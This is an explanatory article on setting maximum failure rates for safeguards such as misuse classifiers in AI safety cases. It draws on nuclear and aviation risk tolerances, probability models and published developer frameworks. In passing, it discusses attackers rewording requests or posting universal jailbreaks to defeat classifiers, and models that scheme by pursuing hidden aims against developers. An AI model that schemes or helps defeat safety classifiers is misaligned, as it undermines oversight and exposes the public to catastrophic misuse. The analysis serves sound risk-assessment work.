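# Setting maximum failure rates in AI safety cases when the risk model is uncertain

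## What is a failure-rate threshold in a safety case?

A failure-rate threshold is the highest rate at which a system or safeguard may fail if the resulting harm is to stay within an accepted limit. For example, companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, commonly safeguard them with a classifier. This second program reads each request and blocks it if it asks for help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. No classifier catches every dangerous request, so whoever approves the model for release has to decide the highest acceptable rate of misses.

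Such numbers are routine in aviation and nuclear power but not yet in AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed the main regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and found that none gives a number for acceptable risk.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a developer argues that a threshold is right and that a system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The developer states an objective. In the paper's example, the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The developer also states the scope, meaning the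 system, users and safeguards that the argument covers. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material, such as test results, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

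Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such a structure for a hypothetical developer whose safeguards block dangerous requests. Their top claim is that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths per year. It rests on smaller claims:

- the test requests resemble what real users would send;
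- the red team, people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards, is on average more competent than the novices it stands in for;
- the model behaves in tests as it will in use;
- the developer can bring the risk down within about a month of seeing it rise.

If one of these is false, the top claim loses its support, however good the test results look.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance. Making a safety case work is harder for AI because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change the model after the case is finished.

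### How tolerance, risk model and threshold fit together

The objective in a safety case expresses a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of harm that someone accepts, stated as likelihood and severity over a period. Different industries set different tolerances. A tolerance in deaths per year cannot be compared directly with a classifier's test result in misses per hundred requests. A risk model connects the two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as both laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is.

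For the dangerous-request safeguard, the steps might be that someone sends a dangerous request, the classifier misses it, the model gives a useful answer, the person tries to cause harm, the attempt succeeds, and people die. Suppose analysts estimate every step except the classifier's miss rate, and someone sets the tolerance. The miss rate is then the only unknown, and the failure-rate threshold is the highest miss rate that keeps the risk within the tolerance.

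So the threshold changes whenever the tolerance or the model changes. In a simple model, if analysts halve their estimate of how many missed requests lead to an attempt, the threshold can double even though the classifier is the same. The developer can also work in the other direction, using the model to estimate risk from a measured miss rate and then comparing that estimate with the tolerance.

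Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and that engineers check whether a system meets it. This separates the value judgement from the measurement. But without a risk model, the authority cannot tell how much harm its chosen probability permits.

Frontier developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies as the most common approach in their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give working instructions for a weapon, that triggers extra safety measures. Ability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that risk also depends on how many malicious people use the model, how capable and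 willing they are, and how well prepared society is. Touzet and colleagues similarly describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. Koessler and colleagues still advised companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds, because estimates of risk were too unreliable, and to use risk tolerances to help set those thresholds. A capability threshold specifies when a model needs safeguards but not how well they have to work.

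Published safety cases for real frontier models have not filled that gap. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking for quantified risks, targets for reducing them and an analysis of the failures that remain. The external reviewers had no such documents because DeepMind had not published any with its safety case.

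### Units and the operational profile

A hypothetical chatbot receives a million queries a day. A hundred of them are dangerous requests, and the classifier misses one. Each dangerous request is a demand, meaning an occasion on which the safeguard has to work. The same performance gives very different failure rates depending on the unit: one per hundred demands, one per million queries, or one per day.

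| Unit | Failure rate | What else the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| per query | 1 in 1,000,000 | share of queries that are dangerous |
| per demand | 1 in 100 | mix of dangerous requests |
| per hour | about 0.04 | that mix, and dangerous requests per hour |
| per year | 365 | that mix, and dangerous requests per year |

A company could truthfully report this classifier's failure rate as one in a million queries or as one in a hundred dangerous requests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that such measures are not interchangeable. A failure probability per demand suits a device that acts only when called on, and a rate per hour or mile suits one that runs all the time. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, has separate scales for the two. In its tables, as Intertek (2026) reproduces them, the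 strictest level allows a dangerous failure probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per demand for rarely used functions, and between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour for functions in frequent or constant use. Limits in civil aviation are usually set per flight hour, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains.

Any stated failure rate needs a rule for what counts as one demand, and with a chatbot that may not be obvious. If someone spreads a dangerous question over ten messages, an assessor could count one demand or ten. For one kind of system, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts each complete input to the workflow as one demand.

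It also needs an operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take this idea from software engineering, where the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. If requests of kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of all demands, and the safeguard fails on a fraction $q_k$ of them, the probability of failure on demand is

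$$\text{PFD} = \sum_k p_k\, q_k .$$

Suppose the hypothetical classifier catches every plainly worded request and misses one in ten disguised ones. With 90 plain requests and 10 disguised ones, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If half the requests are disguised, it rises to 5%, even though the classifier has not changed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway detector that finds people on the tracks with 99.9999% sensitivity, which means it misses at most one in a million *in the environment for which the figure holds*.

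When a classifier blocks people's requests, they reword them, so the profile shifts towards whatever gets through. A railway's environment does not adapt to the detector in this way. For this reason, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release. Small differences in wording matter even when nobody is trying to get past the safeguards. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor format changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

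### What scale does to a small probability

At one failure per million queries and a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. If failures are independent of each other, the chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

The chance of at least one failure in a week exceeds 99.9%. Improving the safeguard a thousandfold, to one failure per billion queries, still leaves about a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure. By this definition, the invented chatbot's reliability over one day is 37%.

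Much of this arithmetic depends on failures being independent. Suppose that on one day in a hundred someone posts a trick online that defeats the classifier and all hundred dangerous requests get through, while on the other 99 days none do. The average is still one failure a day, so a threshold on the average rate would not distinguish this case from one with independent failures. But the chance of any failure on a given day has dropped to 1%, and failures now happen a hundred at a time. The trick is what engineers call a common cause, a single fault or condition that makes many safeguards or trials fail together.

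### Chance and lack of knowledge

Someone who knew the exact failure probability still could not predict how many failures will happen tomorrow. If failures are independent and average one a day, there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. A list of possible values with the probability of each is called a probability distribution. In its 2017 guidance NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls random variation like that in the number of failures aleatory uncertainty, and study cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the failure probability is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and it can be reduced by research and testing. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into three types.

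**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the true value of a number in the risk model, such as the classifier's miss rate or the number of dangerous requests a day. Analysts express it as a distribution over the values they consider possible. They might put the 50th percentile of the miss rate at 1% and the 95th at 5%, which means they see a 50% chance that the true rate is below 1% and a 95% chance that it is below 5%.

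Tests can narrow that range, and assessors report the result in one of two ways. One is a 95% upper confidence bound, which comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the same test, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Zhao stresses that "below 1%, with 95% confidence" contains two separate numbers, one about the system and one about the assessment. The other way is to start from a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates that the assessor writes down before seeing the results and then updates with them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the problem of priors with a coin that has landed heads three times in ten tosses. An assessor who first considered every bias equally likely would now estimate a one-third chance of heads, while one whose initial belief in a fair coin carried the weight of twenty earlier tosses would estimate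 43%. When failures are rare and data scarce, the choice of prior can affect the estimate as much as the test results do.

**Model uncertainty** means not knowing whether the structure of the risk model is right. The NRC uses the term when several modelling approaches are available and none is clearly more correct. An analyst modelling the safeguard could assume that every dangerous request has the same independent chance of getting through. Clymer and colleagues instead model the time attackers must spend evading the safeguards, and ask how many would give up. The choice matters if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request. The first model would predict that most of that person's later requests fail, when in fact they would all succeed.

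**Completeness uncertainty** means not knowing whether the risk model leaves out pathways to harm. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues claim that the assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices along one pathway. This claim does not account for a thief who copies the model and runs it without the classifier, and even a perfect classifier would not stop him. For omissions that analysts know about, the NRC recommends a pessimistic calculation to show that their effect is small. For unknown omissions, it relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

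### Why an average score says little about the tail

Two classifiers can each block 99% of the dangerous requests in a test set but fail in different ways. Suppose the first misses a random 1% of every kind of request, while the second misses everything written in one rare language and nothing else. Anyone who discovers the second classifier's gap can get through every time by writing in that language. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that when a system passes 99.9% of a benchmark, an assessor learns more from the few cases it failed than from the score, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures.

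The tail is the rare, extreme end of a distribution, whether of failure probabilities across kinds of request, of the harm that failures cause, or of plausible risk estimates. Engineers concerned with ordinary reliability can often safely neglect it. Zhao retells a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of what an engineer gains by fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. This reasoning fails when a single failure could kill thousands, or when people go looking for the rare fault.

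Navaie goes further and doubts that a specific numerical target makes sense for AI alignment, the problem of keeping a system's aims compatible with human values. Alignment lacks aviation's accident records, well-defined ways of failing and fairly stable conditions. The objection is weaker for a classifier if its requests can be counted and there is an agreed test for what counts as a miss. But it still applies to the later steps of the risk model, from a missed request to an attempt and from an attempt to deaths, where analysts have little data.

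## How much risk counts as tolerable?

A frontier AI developer that wants to state its risk tolerance in numbers could borrow from industries whose regulators have done so for decades. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how those regulators arrive at their figures. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits, but most appear to have copied another industry or country. A regulator also has to choose what to limit, such as one person's chance of dying, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once, or the difference in risk between a new system and the one it replaces.

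### Limits on one person's risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety, sorts risks of death into three bands. It devised them for nuclear power stations and extended them to all industry in 2001, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk is unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable for both. A risk between these limits is tolerable, provided that whoever runs the activity reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

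The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, builds on these bands. The table gives its main figures for accidents, from the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

| Event | Unacceptable above (per year) | Broadly acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| A given person dies from radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
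| Someone off site receives a dose above 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 or more people die | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

ONR works with doses and deaths, while many countries also use a measure based on damage to the reactor core. Operators must show that large releases of radioactive material, those requiring protective action without a limit in time or area, are either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR doesn't specify a frequency for these releases.

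ONR stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, and they expect the operator to keep it under control and reduce it when possible. Most of the figures are guidance for inspectors, not law. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whichever band it falls in. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running for a while if its operator can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down.

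A limit on each person's risk can still allow many deaths when a product reaches everyone. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of a chatbot, about 8,000 people would die each year, even though each person's risk would be at the edge of what Britain calls broadly acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cautioned that the nuclear limits do not apply exactly to other industries, partly because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

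### Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

A hundred accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a hundred can give every individual the same risk. Many regulators nevertheless want accidents that kill a hundred people to be more than a hundred times rarer than accidents that kill one. They express the limit as a line on an F-N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

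If accidents ten times as large may happen a tenth as often, the limit permits the same expected number of deaths at every size. The Dutch nuclear limit is steeper. As Koessler and colleagues report it, the highest permitted probability per year is

$$P(10N \text{ deaths}) = \frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}.$$

The maximum probability is therefore 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100, so the permitted expected deaths fall by a factor of ten.

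Regulators disagree far more about large accidents than about individual risk. The annual probability they accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end, where even 1 in a billion is unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues' example objective for an AI safety case, under 1 in 10 million per year for 1,000 or more deaths, would satisfy the British limit but could exceed the Swiss one a hundredfold.

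How much total risk a limit allows also depends on how many pathways to harm it covers. US rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits. An AI developer that applied one tolerance separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept three times that much risk overall.

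The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but they note that someone might take several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help. A yearly average can also hide a dangerous month. ONR expects operators to justify periods of heightened risk individually, not only by averaging them with quieter ones. For the hypothetical classifier that screens dangerous requests, the weeks after someone posts a new jailbreak would be such a period.

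### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose a second classifier would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths a year and preventing a death is worth $10 million, so the benefit is $4 million a year. If the classifier costs $5 million a year, the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly, so the developer should install it. If it costs $400 million a year, the developer could reasonably refuse.

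ONR does not always expect such a calculation. It starts from good practice, meaning measures it already recognises as satisfying the law in similar cases, and then asks whether going further would be practicable. One attraction for AI is that the standard rises as better safeguards become available. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

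ALARP has another weakness for a young technology, because the best anyone can do may still be too dangerous. A good traffic-sign recogniser might misread one stop sign in 200. Even if nobody could improve it at reasonable cost, a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way to other drivers.

Some safety engineers therefore propose that a safety case for an AI component argue two claims separately. The first is that the failure rate is below a numerical target, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is practicable at every stage of building and running the component. For the second claim, the developer would continue with each safety measure until further gains cost too much. It would not set a fixed target for each measure, because nobody knows, for instance, what share of a network's neurons a test set has to activate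 before the network counts as well tested. The developer has to spend enough to meet the harder of the two claims. The engineers' example is a driverless industrial vehicle that has to recognise when a person is giving way to it, not a language model.

### Comparison with existing systems and natural mortality

The numerical target in such a safety case can come from a comparison. Under a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Standards for automated vehicles include a related idea, "positive risk balance", which includes the expectation that the vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers.

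Other regulators compare a technology's risks with those of ordinary life. Under the rule of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system may add only slightly to the existing death rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals similarly limit the risk of early death or fatal cancer from a plant to less than 0.1% of the background risk. This comparison usually produces a much stricter target than a comparison with human drivers.

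Maritime regulators also considered benefits. They chose aviation as a model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Using company revenue to measure benefit, they estimated aviation's economic benefit per death and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out much of the value of, say, a basic scientific discovery.

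All these comparisons need a suitable baseline. A self-driving car can be compared with human drivers, but it is less clear what a general-purpose chatbot replaces. For a person planning an attack, the alternative might be a search engine, an expert or another company's chatbot.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can state its tolerance as a cap on either the total risk of some harm or the marginal risk, which is the risk its own model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They want the added risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

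The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% per year, and a rule lets each new model add 0.1 percentage points. If the baseline stays fixed at 1%, the total cannot pass 1.1%. But if the baseline for each model includes every model released before it, ten releases can raise the total to 2%, and every one of them will have complied. A rule that allowed a 10% relative increase per release would be worse still, since

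$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6,$$

and ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6%.

Some developers have written moving baselines into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta committed to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

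This is partly reasonable, because a company's safeguards protect few people if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But under this approach the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, and no company is responsible for the total risk. Koessler and colleagues foresee a worse version, in which companies count models that they expect competitors to release, and each behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will. A cap on total risk would avoid this, but no single developer can enforce one.

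### The case for and against numerical tolerances in AI

Koessler and colleagues, who call a risk tolerance a "risk threshold", say its main advantage is that it concerns harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Tolerances in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard and divide its safety budget between them, although they concede that risk estimates alone could achieve this. A company that commits to a figure before estimating the risk also cannot adjust its tolerance to fit the estimate. A regulator that set only the tolerance would leave companies free to find better safeguards.

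Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A 2024 paper pointed to the small number of past incidents, which leaves analysts dependent on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

Companies would have a motive to produce low estimates, too. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each step of a biological attack, from the first idea to release. This would make it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate, but it would not help if the list of steps were wrong.

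A common objection is that an AI developer, like an electricity supplier, cannot foresee or answer for everything people do with its product. One reply is that a regulator can apply the tolerance only to certain harms, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no intermediate company could be held responsible. Someone would still have to decide how much a life is worth, or how cautious to be when so little is known, but companies already make such decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

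A company could use a tolerance directly, by estimating the risk before each release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. Or it could use the tolerance indirectly, by working out from a risk model how capable an AI model would have to be before the risk exceeded the tolerance, and setting its capability threshold at that level. At release it would then only have to test what the AI model can do. US nuclear regulators do something comparable when they use safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

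Koessler and colleagues favour the indirect use and allow the direct one as a supplement, but they would not let a risk estimate settle the decision by itself in either case. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the tolerance might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

The indirect route makes the uncertainty less visible but does not remove it. If analysts overestimate how hard it is to turn good instructions into a working weapon, they will set the capability threshold too high. Later tests of the model's ability will not reveal this mistake, even if the company runs them carefully.

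### What developers and lawmakers state

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve stated a tolerance that combined a severity with a probability. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each received 10% on that criterion for partial steps. Meta's was to say it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. Meta also scored highest on defining a tolerance in any form, including in words, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

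The developers did specify severities. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. xAI's death threshold is close to the 100 deaths in British nuclear guidance, but ONR sets an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for that outcome, and xAI set no such limit.

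The developers also set no numerical standard for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no developer scored above 10% on this criterion. A safety case for the hypothetical classifier would need a limit of this kind, which cannot be derived from a severity alone. A developer that only promises to prevent attacks with 100 deaths could defend a miss rate of 1% or 20%, depending on how small a chance of such an attack it privately considers good enough.

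The scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and they involve subjective judgement. Companies also revise these documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Companies can weaken a commitment more easily when it contains no figure for outsiders to compare across versions.

Like developers, California lawmakers have not set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks it covers by the size of the harm. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them, so a company that states no tolerance cannot be fined for exceeding it.

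In October 2026 Anthropic presented a draft federal bill to US lawmakers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The reported terms don't include a probability, so officials would have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm is enough to stop a release.

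### Why developers leave out the probability

Some critics see the missing numbers as a sign of overconfidence. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, but represents only its authors' views. The paper argues that a developer that lists the dangers it can foresee and guards only against those is treating all other dangers as negligible without having shown that they are.

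Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company made no commitments about highly persuasive models because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough, yet in the same policy it promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving persuasion out, though an estimate putting its risk below some percentage would. They similarly argue that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, so a developer that treats the result as the model's limit ignores the chance that its testers missed something.

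They want a process that produces calibrated risk estimates, before and after safeguards, for both known and unknown pathways, but they do not insist on fixed numbers in the framework itself. They would accept even a guess at first, because others could then criticise it and the company could update it. They note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

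Collman and colleagues also suspect that developers leave numbers out of their frameworks because honest ones would look unacceptable. Developers do have that incentive, but they would also leave numbers out if they didn't trust the available estimates, so the omission is weak evidence of motive.

The reasons developers themselves give concern the state of the science. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it regarded its capability levels for that risk as exploratory. Cohere excluded self-replicating AI and radiological and nuclear risks because it considered research into their likelihood immature.

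These are good reasons to put a wide range around an *estimate* of risk, but weaker reasons not to state a *tolerance*, because a company chooses how much risk to accept. It can say that it would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing 100 deaths, while admitting that it cannot yet tell whether it meets that limit.

When little is known about a risk, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation lets its inspectors concentrate on the hazard, meaning how much harm an accident could do. An AI developer that specifies only a severity of harm does much the same, except that the inspectors also have a limit they can check risk estimates against once the estimates improve.

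## How is a maximum failure rate derived from a risk model?

A developer that has stated a tolerance can turn it into a failure-rate threshold by division. Suppose a safeguard faces N demands a year and fails on each with probability p, and each failure leads to a severe event with probability c. The expected number of severe events per year is N × p × c. If the tolerance is T events per year, the highest acceptable failure probability is

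$$p_{\max} = \frac{T}{Nc}.$$

Take a hypothetical chatbot whose classifier faces 100,000 dangerous requests a year, about 270 a day. Its developer tolerates one mass-casualty attack per 10,000 years, and analysts estimate that one missed request in 10,000 leads to such an attack. Then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-4}}{10^{5} \times 10^{-4}} = 10^{-5}.$$

The classifier may miss at most one dangerous request in 100,000, which is about one a year. A classifier that missed one in 100 would exceed the threshold by a factor of 1,000, and the developer should then expect an attack every ten years.

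The threshold is proportional to the tolerance. If the developer adopted the British nuclear regulator's upper limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents with 100 or more deaths, the classifier could miss only one request in a million. The threshold also falls as the product grows. If the number of dangerous requests doubles, the classifier's failure rate has to halve to keep the risk the same.

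When Nc is smaller than T, the formula gives a p_max above 1, so the developer needs no safeguard. In the example, this would require c to be below one in a billion, which might happen if the model's instructions were too poor to be useful. As models improve, c rises, and at some level of ability p_max drops below 1. A developer that derives its capability threshold from a tolerance would set the threshold at that level. Above it, the formula gives the highest failure rate the safeguard can have.

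The value of c has to describe the requests that the classifier *misses*, and these may be more dangerous than the average. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 requests are plainly worded and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack if missed. The other 1,000 come from serious attackers who disguise them carefully, and each has a 1 in 100 chance. The average is still about 1 in 10,000. But if the one miss a year is always a disguised request, the expected frequency of attacks is 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times the tolerance, even though the classifier meets its threshold. To avoid this, analysts can do the sum separately for each kind of request:

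$$\sum_k N_k\, p_k\, c_k \le T.$$

The developer could then let the classifier miss about one plain request in 10,000, as long as it missed no more than nine disguised requests in a million.

### Dividing the budget among pathways and safeguards

A tolerance usually covers several pathways to harm, so the developer must divide it among them. It might assign half of its 1 in 10,000 per year to missed requests and 30% to theft of the model, and reserve 20% for pathways that nobody has modelled. The classifier's threshold then halves, to five misses in a million. Expected frequencies add up whether or not the pathways are independent, so any division that adds up to T respects the tolerance. The developer can therefore give the larger share to whichever pathway is more expensive to make safe.

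Safeguards in series work differently, because a request does harm only if it gets past all of them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a request meets an input classifier, then the assistant's own training to refuse, then an output classifier that reviews the request and the answer together. The probability that all three fail is

$$p = p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2},$$

where $p_{2|1}$ is the chance that the refusal training fails on a request that the input classifier has missed, and $p_{3|1,2}$ is the chance that the output classifier fails on a request that has got past both. The developer in the running example could meet its threshold of 1 in 100,000 with failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100.

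Multiplying the safeguards' separately measured failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that each fails no more often on requests that got past the others than on dangerous requests in general. However, requests that get past one safeguard are likely to be the difficult ones. If the output classifier misses 1 in 100 of all dangerous requests but half of those that reach it, the combined failure rate is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the threshold. If it misses everything that gets past the other two, perhaps because its developer trained both classifiers on the same examples, it adds no protection. The developer can check for independence by testing each safeguard on requests that the earlier ones missed, but collecting enough of these takes a great many test requests.

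Risk models contain the same two kinds of combination. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a criminal who has to break into a company's systems *and* run malicious code there. For steps that must all succeed, they multiply the probabilities. But the criminal can break in either by deceiving an employee *or* by exploiting a software flaw. For alternatives that succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is

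$$1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j).$$

If people can reach the hypothetical chatbot through a website, a phone app and a programming interface, each with separate safeguards that fail once in 100,000 tries, an attacker who tries all three has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through. Extra ways in therefore raise the failure rate, though extra layers of protection can lower it. When something such as the attacker's skill affects several steps, Murray and colleagues add it to the model as a shared cause instead of treating those steps as independent.

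### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators require that any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. JAA's *System Design and Analysis* explains where the figure comes from. (The JAA, or Joint Aviation Authorities, was a body of European regulators.) The derivation has four steps:

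1. Past records show about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Faults in aircraft systems account for about 10% of these, or one accident per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. An aircraft has about 100 possible "failure conditions" that would prevent safe flight and landing.
4. If each gets an equal share of the budget, its limit is one per billion hours.

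In symbols,

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

The tolerance in this derivation comes from a comparison with existing aircraft, but the JAA calls the figure of 100 failure conditions arbitrary. Regulators needed some figure because, without one, engineers would have to analyse every system on the aircraft together before anyone could tell whether a design met the overall target. With a fixed share of the target for each failure condition, they can check the conditions separately. But if an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at the limit, the accident rate from system faults would be three times the target.

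The overall risk can also be much larger than the risk each limit allows. Suppose a type of airliner flies 60 million hours over the fleet's life. A single failure condition at its limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring, but a hundred such conditions would cause six accidents on average.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's current regulator plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. An air taxi with only 20 catastrophic failure conditions would then have to be five times safer than the original target required. An AI developer that borrowed the figure would have a more basic problem, because it has no historical accident rate to start from and no count of the ways its system can fail.

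Aircraft designers also need to know how often a safeguard will have to work, which is the N of the basic rule. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists accepted figures for some conditions. It lists two figures for the share of flights that require a stall warning, 1 in 100 from in-service observation and 4 in a million from a Dutch study. To reach the same level of safety, the warning system would have to be 2,500 times as reliable with the higher figure as with the lower one. For conditions without accepted data, a manufacturer has to justify any probability below 1. A chatbot developer that followed this practice and could not defend its estimate of c would have to set c to 1. In the running example, p_max would then fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

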